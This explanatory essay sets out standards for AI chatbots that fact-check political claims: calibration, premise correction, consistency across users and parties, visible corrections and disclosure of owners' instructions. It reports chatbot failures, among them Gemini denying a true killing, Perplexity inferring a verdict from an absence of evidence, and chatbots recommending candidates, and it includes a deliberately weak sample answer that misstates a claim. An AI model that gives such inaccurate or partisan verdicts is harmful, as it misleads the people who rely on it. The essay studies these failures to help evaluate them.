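Suppose a checker is right about 80% of claims but always states 95% confidence. Its average cost is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.90, or about 0.18. If it stated 80%, its average cost would be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. In general, a checker that states confidence *p* and is right with probability *q* has an average cost of

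(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. So a checker can't improve its long-run score by stating more or less confidence than its record justifies.

A checker needs to be well calibrated and also able to tell true claims from false ones. About half of the posts that people ask Grok to check are true, so a bot that answered "51% likely to be true" every time would be well calibrated but wouldn't help users learn which posts are true. Its Brier score would be about 0.25, the same as for someone with no information.

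OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, ranks answers in much the same way. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, giving no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If giving no answer counts as 50% confidence, the Brier penalty rises in that order.

There is no good current result for political claims, because the PolitiFact test, VeriTaS and NewsBench scored verdicts, not stated probabilities. Evidence on abstention is also patchy. GPT-5.2 almost never accepted the fake claims in the LiveFact benchmark, and when it failed, it was usually by declining to give a verdict. Other systems have treated a lack of evidence as grounds for a verdict. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to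 the broadcaster, he had not. It should have said that the site didn't settle the question.

### Correcting a false premise first

When a question assumes a false claim is true, the model should correct it in the first sentence. Many users read no further, so Meta AI's caution in the sixth paragraph of an answer did little good. The opening also affects the rest of the answer, because a language model generates each piece of text as a continuation of what it has already written.

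NPR's scoring is a ready measure because NPR checked whether each answer directly challenged the premise at the start. On average, the chatbots fully debunked about three-quarters of the false stories in July 2026. The results were better for well-known falsehoods about American elections, which no model affirmed more than 4% of the time in the June test.

A test should also include surprising questions whose premises are true. Otherwise a chatbot could get full marks by rejecting every premise. Gemini did harm by denying a true claim when it told people that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered.

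### The same facts for every user

A chatbot that knows or guesses who is asking could give people the facts that suit them. *Consistency AI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 19 models and 100 invented Americans. Each prompt described one person, including age, sex and occupation, then asked for five facts on one of 15 topics, such as vaccines or tariffs. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest possible score.

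The average score was 0.87. Grok-3 scored highest, at 0.91, and Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, scored lowest, at 0.79. Answers varied most on the job market and least on the leaders of the G7 countries.

These scores don't show that the models tailored facts to the user. Chatbots' answers vary even when the same person repeats a question, and Banyas and colleagues report no comparison of that kind. The number of facts to choose from also differs by topic, since there are only seven G7 countries but thousands of possible facts about jobs. Gemma 3, a small Google model, gave one invented person a statement that older workers' participation in the labour force was rising steadily, and gave another a statement that it had fallen during the pandemic and then recovered. Both statements could be true, though they leave different impressions.

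The score doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that gave everyone the same false fact would do very well. It also leaves out 108 questions that models still hadn't answered after several rounds of attempts. In the first round, models failed to answer 1,111 questions, and 79% of those concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. DeepSeek's V3 model gave no valid answer on that topic to 83 of the 100 people in that round. A better test would have the model judge a specific claim many times for the same person, then check whether its verdicts vary more when the person changes.

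Language makes a clearer difference. In the June test of voting questions, the Spanish answers were weaker. One cause may be that chatbots rely mostly on English-language sources. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots on news from six BBC regional services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten sites that the chatbots cited most were primarily in English.

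### One standard for every party

A biased checker might judge a misleading statistic more leniently when it comes from one party than from another. Researchers can test for this by changing the name of the politician who made the claim. For example, Trump's claim that core inflation had fallen to 1.7% used a correct figure for a flattering three-month period. If a Democratic president made the same claim with the same evidence, a fair checker would give it the same verdict and the same warning about the longer period.

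Anthropic used a related method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite political sides, such as requests for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. Another model judged whether the two responses were equally thorough and willing to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

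The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic's model was grading itself and its competitors, although Anthropic published the method so that others could repeat the test. A bigger limitation for fact-checking is that most requests were for help with arguments, not for verdicts. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still judge their factual claims by different standards.

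### Visible correction

A newsroom can correct an article for later readers, but a chatbot normally doesn't alert people who got a wrong answer, even after it starts answering correctly.

Trustworthy checking would require measuring how long a wrong answer lasts after good evidence appears, and how many of the people who received that answer learn that it was wrong. Questioning chatbots daily, as Full Fact does, can measure how long errors last more precisely than its earlier trial, which compared answers only before and after a fact-check.

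None of the chatbot tests measured the second. X offers a partial model by notifying people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later gets a Community Note. A chatbot company could do something similar for its most common wrong answers, since it usually stores users' conversations. But it would have to search private chats to find the people affected, and some of them would dislike that.

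### Disclosure of instructions and owner influence

Users can allow for an owner's interests only if they know what the owner has done, so the owner needs to publish the system prompt, record each change with a date, and explain any special treatment of topics that concern the owner. Outsiders must also be able to verify these disclosures. In 2025, the instructions that xAI later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts included a line missing from its published prompts. One way to check is to query the model through the API with the published prompt and compare the answers with those in the app. A persistent difference would suggest that something else is shaping the app's answers, though it might only be a different model version or search tool.

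A company can also exercise influence by withholding answers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, Google's summaries appeared for 7.5% of political searches, compared with 13.7% of all searches. Google says it is cautious about sensitive topics but does not publish its criteria. Xu and colleagues call for clear public policies on when summaries appear, published accuracy targets for each subject, and support for independent audits. Their own study required a great deal of engineering to cover just 40 days.

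EBU (2025) reports that the European Broadcasting Union and its members were pressing European and national authorities to enforce existing laws on information integrity and digital services. In July 2026 the union called for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news.

### A weak answer and a good one

The claim that "zero illegal aliens have been admitted" shows how these requirements work together. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is true soon after the Washington Examiner's report that the Border Patrol had released some people. A weak answer might read:

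> Yes, that's true. Government data show that no illegal immigrants have entered the United States in the past nine months, thanks to stricter enforcement at the border.

A better one might read:

> The claim is probably not true as stated, though the Border Patrol is releasing far fewer people than it did under President Biden. It could mean that nobody arrested at the border was released into the country. The Department of Homeland Security says this is true, but it is describing its own work, and four sources told the Washington Examiner after the 24 February speech that there had been some releases. There is perhaps a 15% chance that there were none, and the department's detailed release records could settle the question. If the claim instead means that nobody got in illegally, no record can prove it, because the figures leave out people who cross unseen. Officers met people trying to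 cross the southern border illegally nearly 10,000 times in January 2026, down from more than 61,000 a year earlier.

The weak answer changes a statement about releases into one about entries. It also cites "government data" without giving a name or date for the data, and adds an unrequested claim about causes. The better answer gives its conclusion first, separates the two meanings and identifies the interested party. In an app, each factual sentence would link to its source, and the software could add the time of the search.

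The 15% is only an illustration, but it lets someone score the answer later. If records showed releases, the better answer would get a penalty of 0.15², or about 0.02, and the weak answer, which treated the claim as certain, would get a penalty of 1. If the records showed no releases, the penalties would be 0.72 for the better answer and 0 for the weak one. Scores from a few hundred claims can show which checker is more reliable, though a score from a single claim can't.

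Repeated tests are also needed to show whether the chatbot would have treated another president's border agency with the same suspicion, and whether someone who asked tomorrow would get the same facts.

### Rules written by developers, fact-checkers and the US government

Several organisations already have rules covering parts of this list. Signatories to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) code commit to applying one standard to all sides, giving sources that readers can check, disclosing their funding and methods, and correcting mistakes openly. Outside assessors review applicants.

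Banyas and colleagues explain that the July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" sets two conditions for language models that American federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users want factual information or analysis. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". The order also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

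| Standard | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models | Accuracy, stated uncertainty, no agenda of the model's own | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's test | Claude, with rivals for comparison | Equal help for opposing political requests | Anthropic, though others can repeat the test |
| IFCN code | Fact-checking organisations that sign it | One standard, checkable sources, disclosure, open corrections | Outside assessors |
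| US executive order | Models that federal agencies buy | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | The agencies |

The IFCN code covers the most requirements. It is the only one of the four that requires a public corrections policy and the only one that outsiders routinely assess, but it was written for organisations with editors and published articles. The developers' rules deal more directly with how a model should answer, but the company that writes them also decides whether its model has followed them. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC there was now broad agreement that companies should submit to independent auditors with access to their systems.

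The federal order gives companies a financial reason to comply, since they can lose a contract if they break its terms. But it also makes the government a judge of neutrality on subjects in which the government has a stake. The only example the order gives of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left.

### Where the requirements conflict

Balance can conflict with accuracy. If politicians from one party make more false claims, a checker with a single standard will give that party more "false" verdicts. Grok and Perplexity rated Republican posts as inaccurate more often, as have professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people. Forcing the totals to match would require misjudging some claims. The swap test avoids this problem because it keeps the evidence the same and changes only the speaker. Support from people who usually disagree,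 which Community Notes require, is also useful evidence of fairness, but requiring it can prevent an accurate correction from being shown.

Chatbots that declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in 2024 spread fewer falsehoods but also debunked fewer. How often a checker should abstain depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a right verdict earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and an abstention scores zero. A checker that is right with probability *p* should answer only if *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* must exceed *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, as a wrong registration deadline might, the threshold is 90%. A chatbot less than 90% likely to be right about such a deadline should send the voter to the election office.

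Users also want short answers, but the better answer about the border is more than four times as long as the weak one. Telling a model to be brief may make its answers less accurate, as happened when researchers working with the Open Data Institute forced models to be more concise. A short verdict with the evidence underneath would suit more readers, as long as the first sentence isn't misleading on its own.

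The last conflict is between persuasion and autonomy, meaning people's freedom to make up their own minds. OpenAI's first Model Spec, in May 2024, told models not to try to change anyone's mind. In one example, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the model stated the scientific consensus but declined to argue. The 2025 version dropped that rule and instead told models to have no agenda of their own. On factual questions, the conflict may be smaller than it looks. In the *Just the Facts* experiment, an AI told to inform people reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one told to persuade them. A checker can therefore present the evidence, including the evidence against its own verdict, and let readers decide without losing much of its effect.

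Choosing a candidate differs from checking claims because it depends on a voter's values as well as on facts. Before the 2026 midterms, NPR pressed five chatbots for advice, and four listed candidates to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny. Even a chatbot that met every requirement for checking the candidates' claims should not make that choice.
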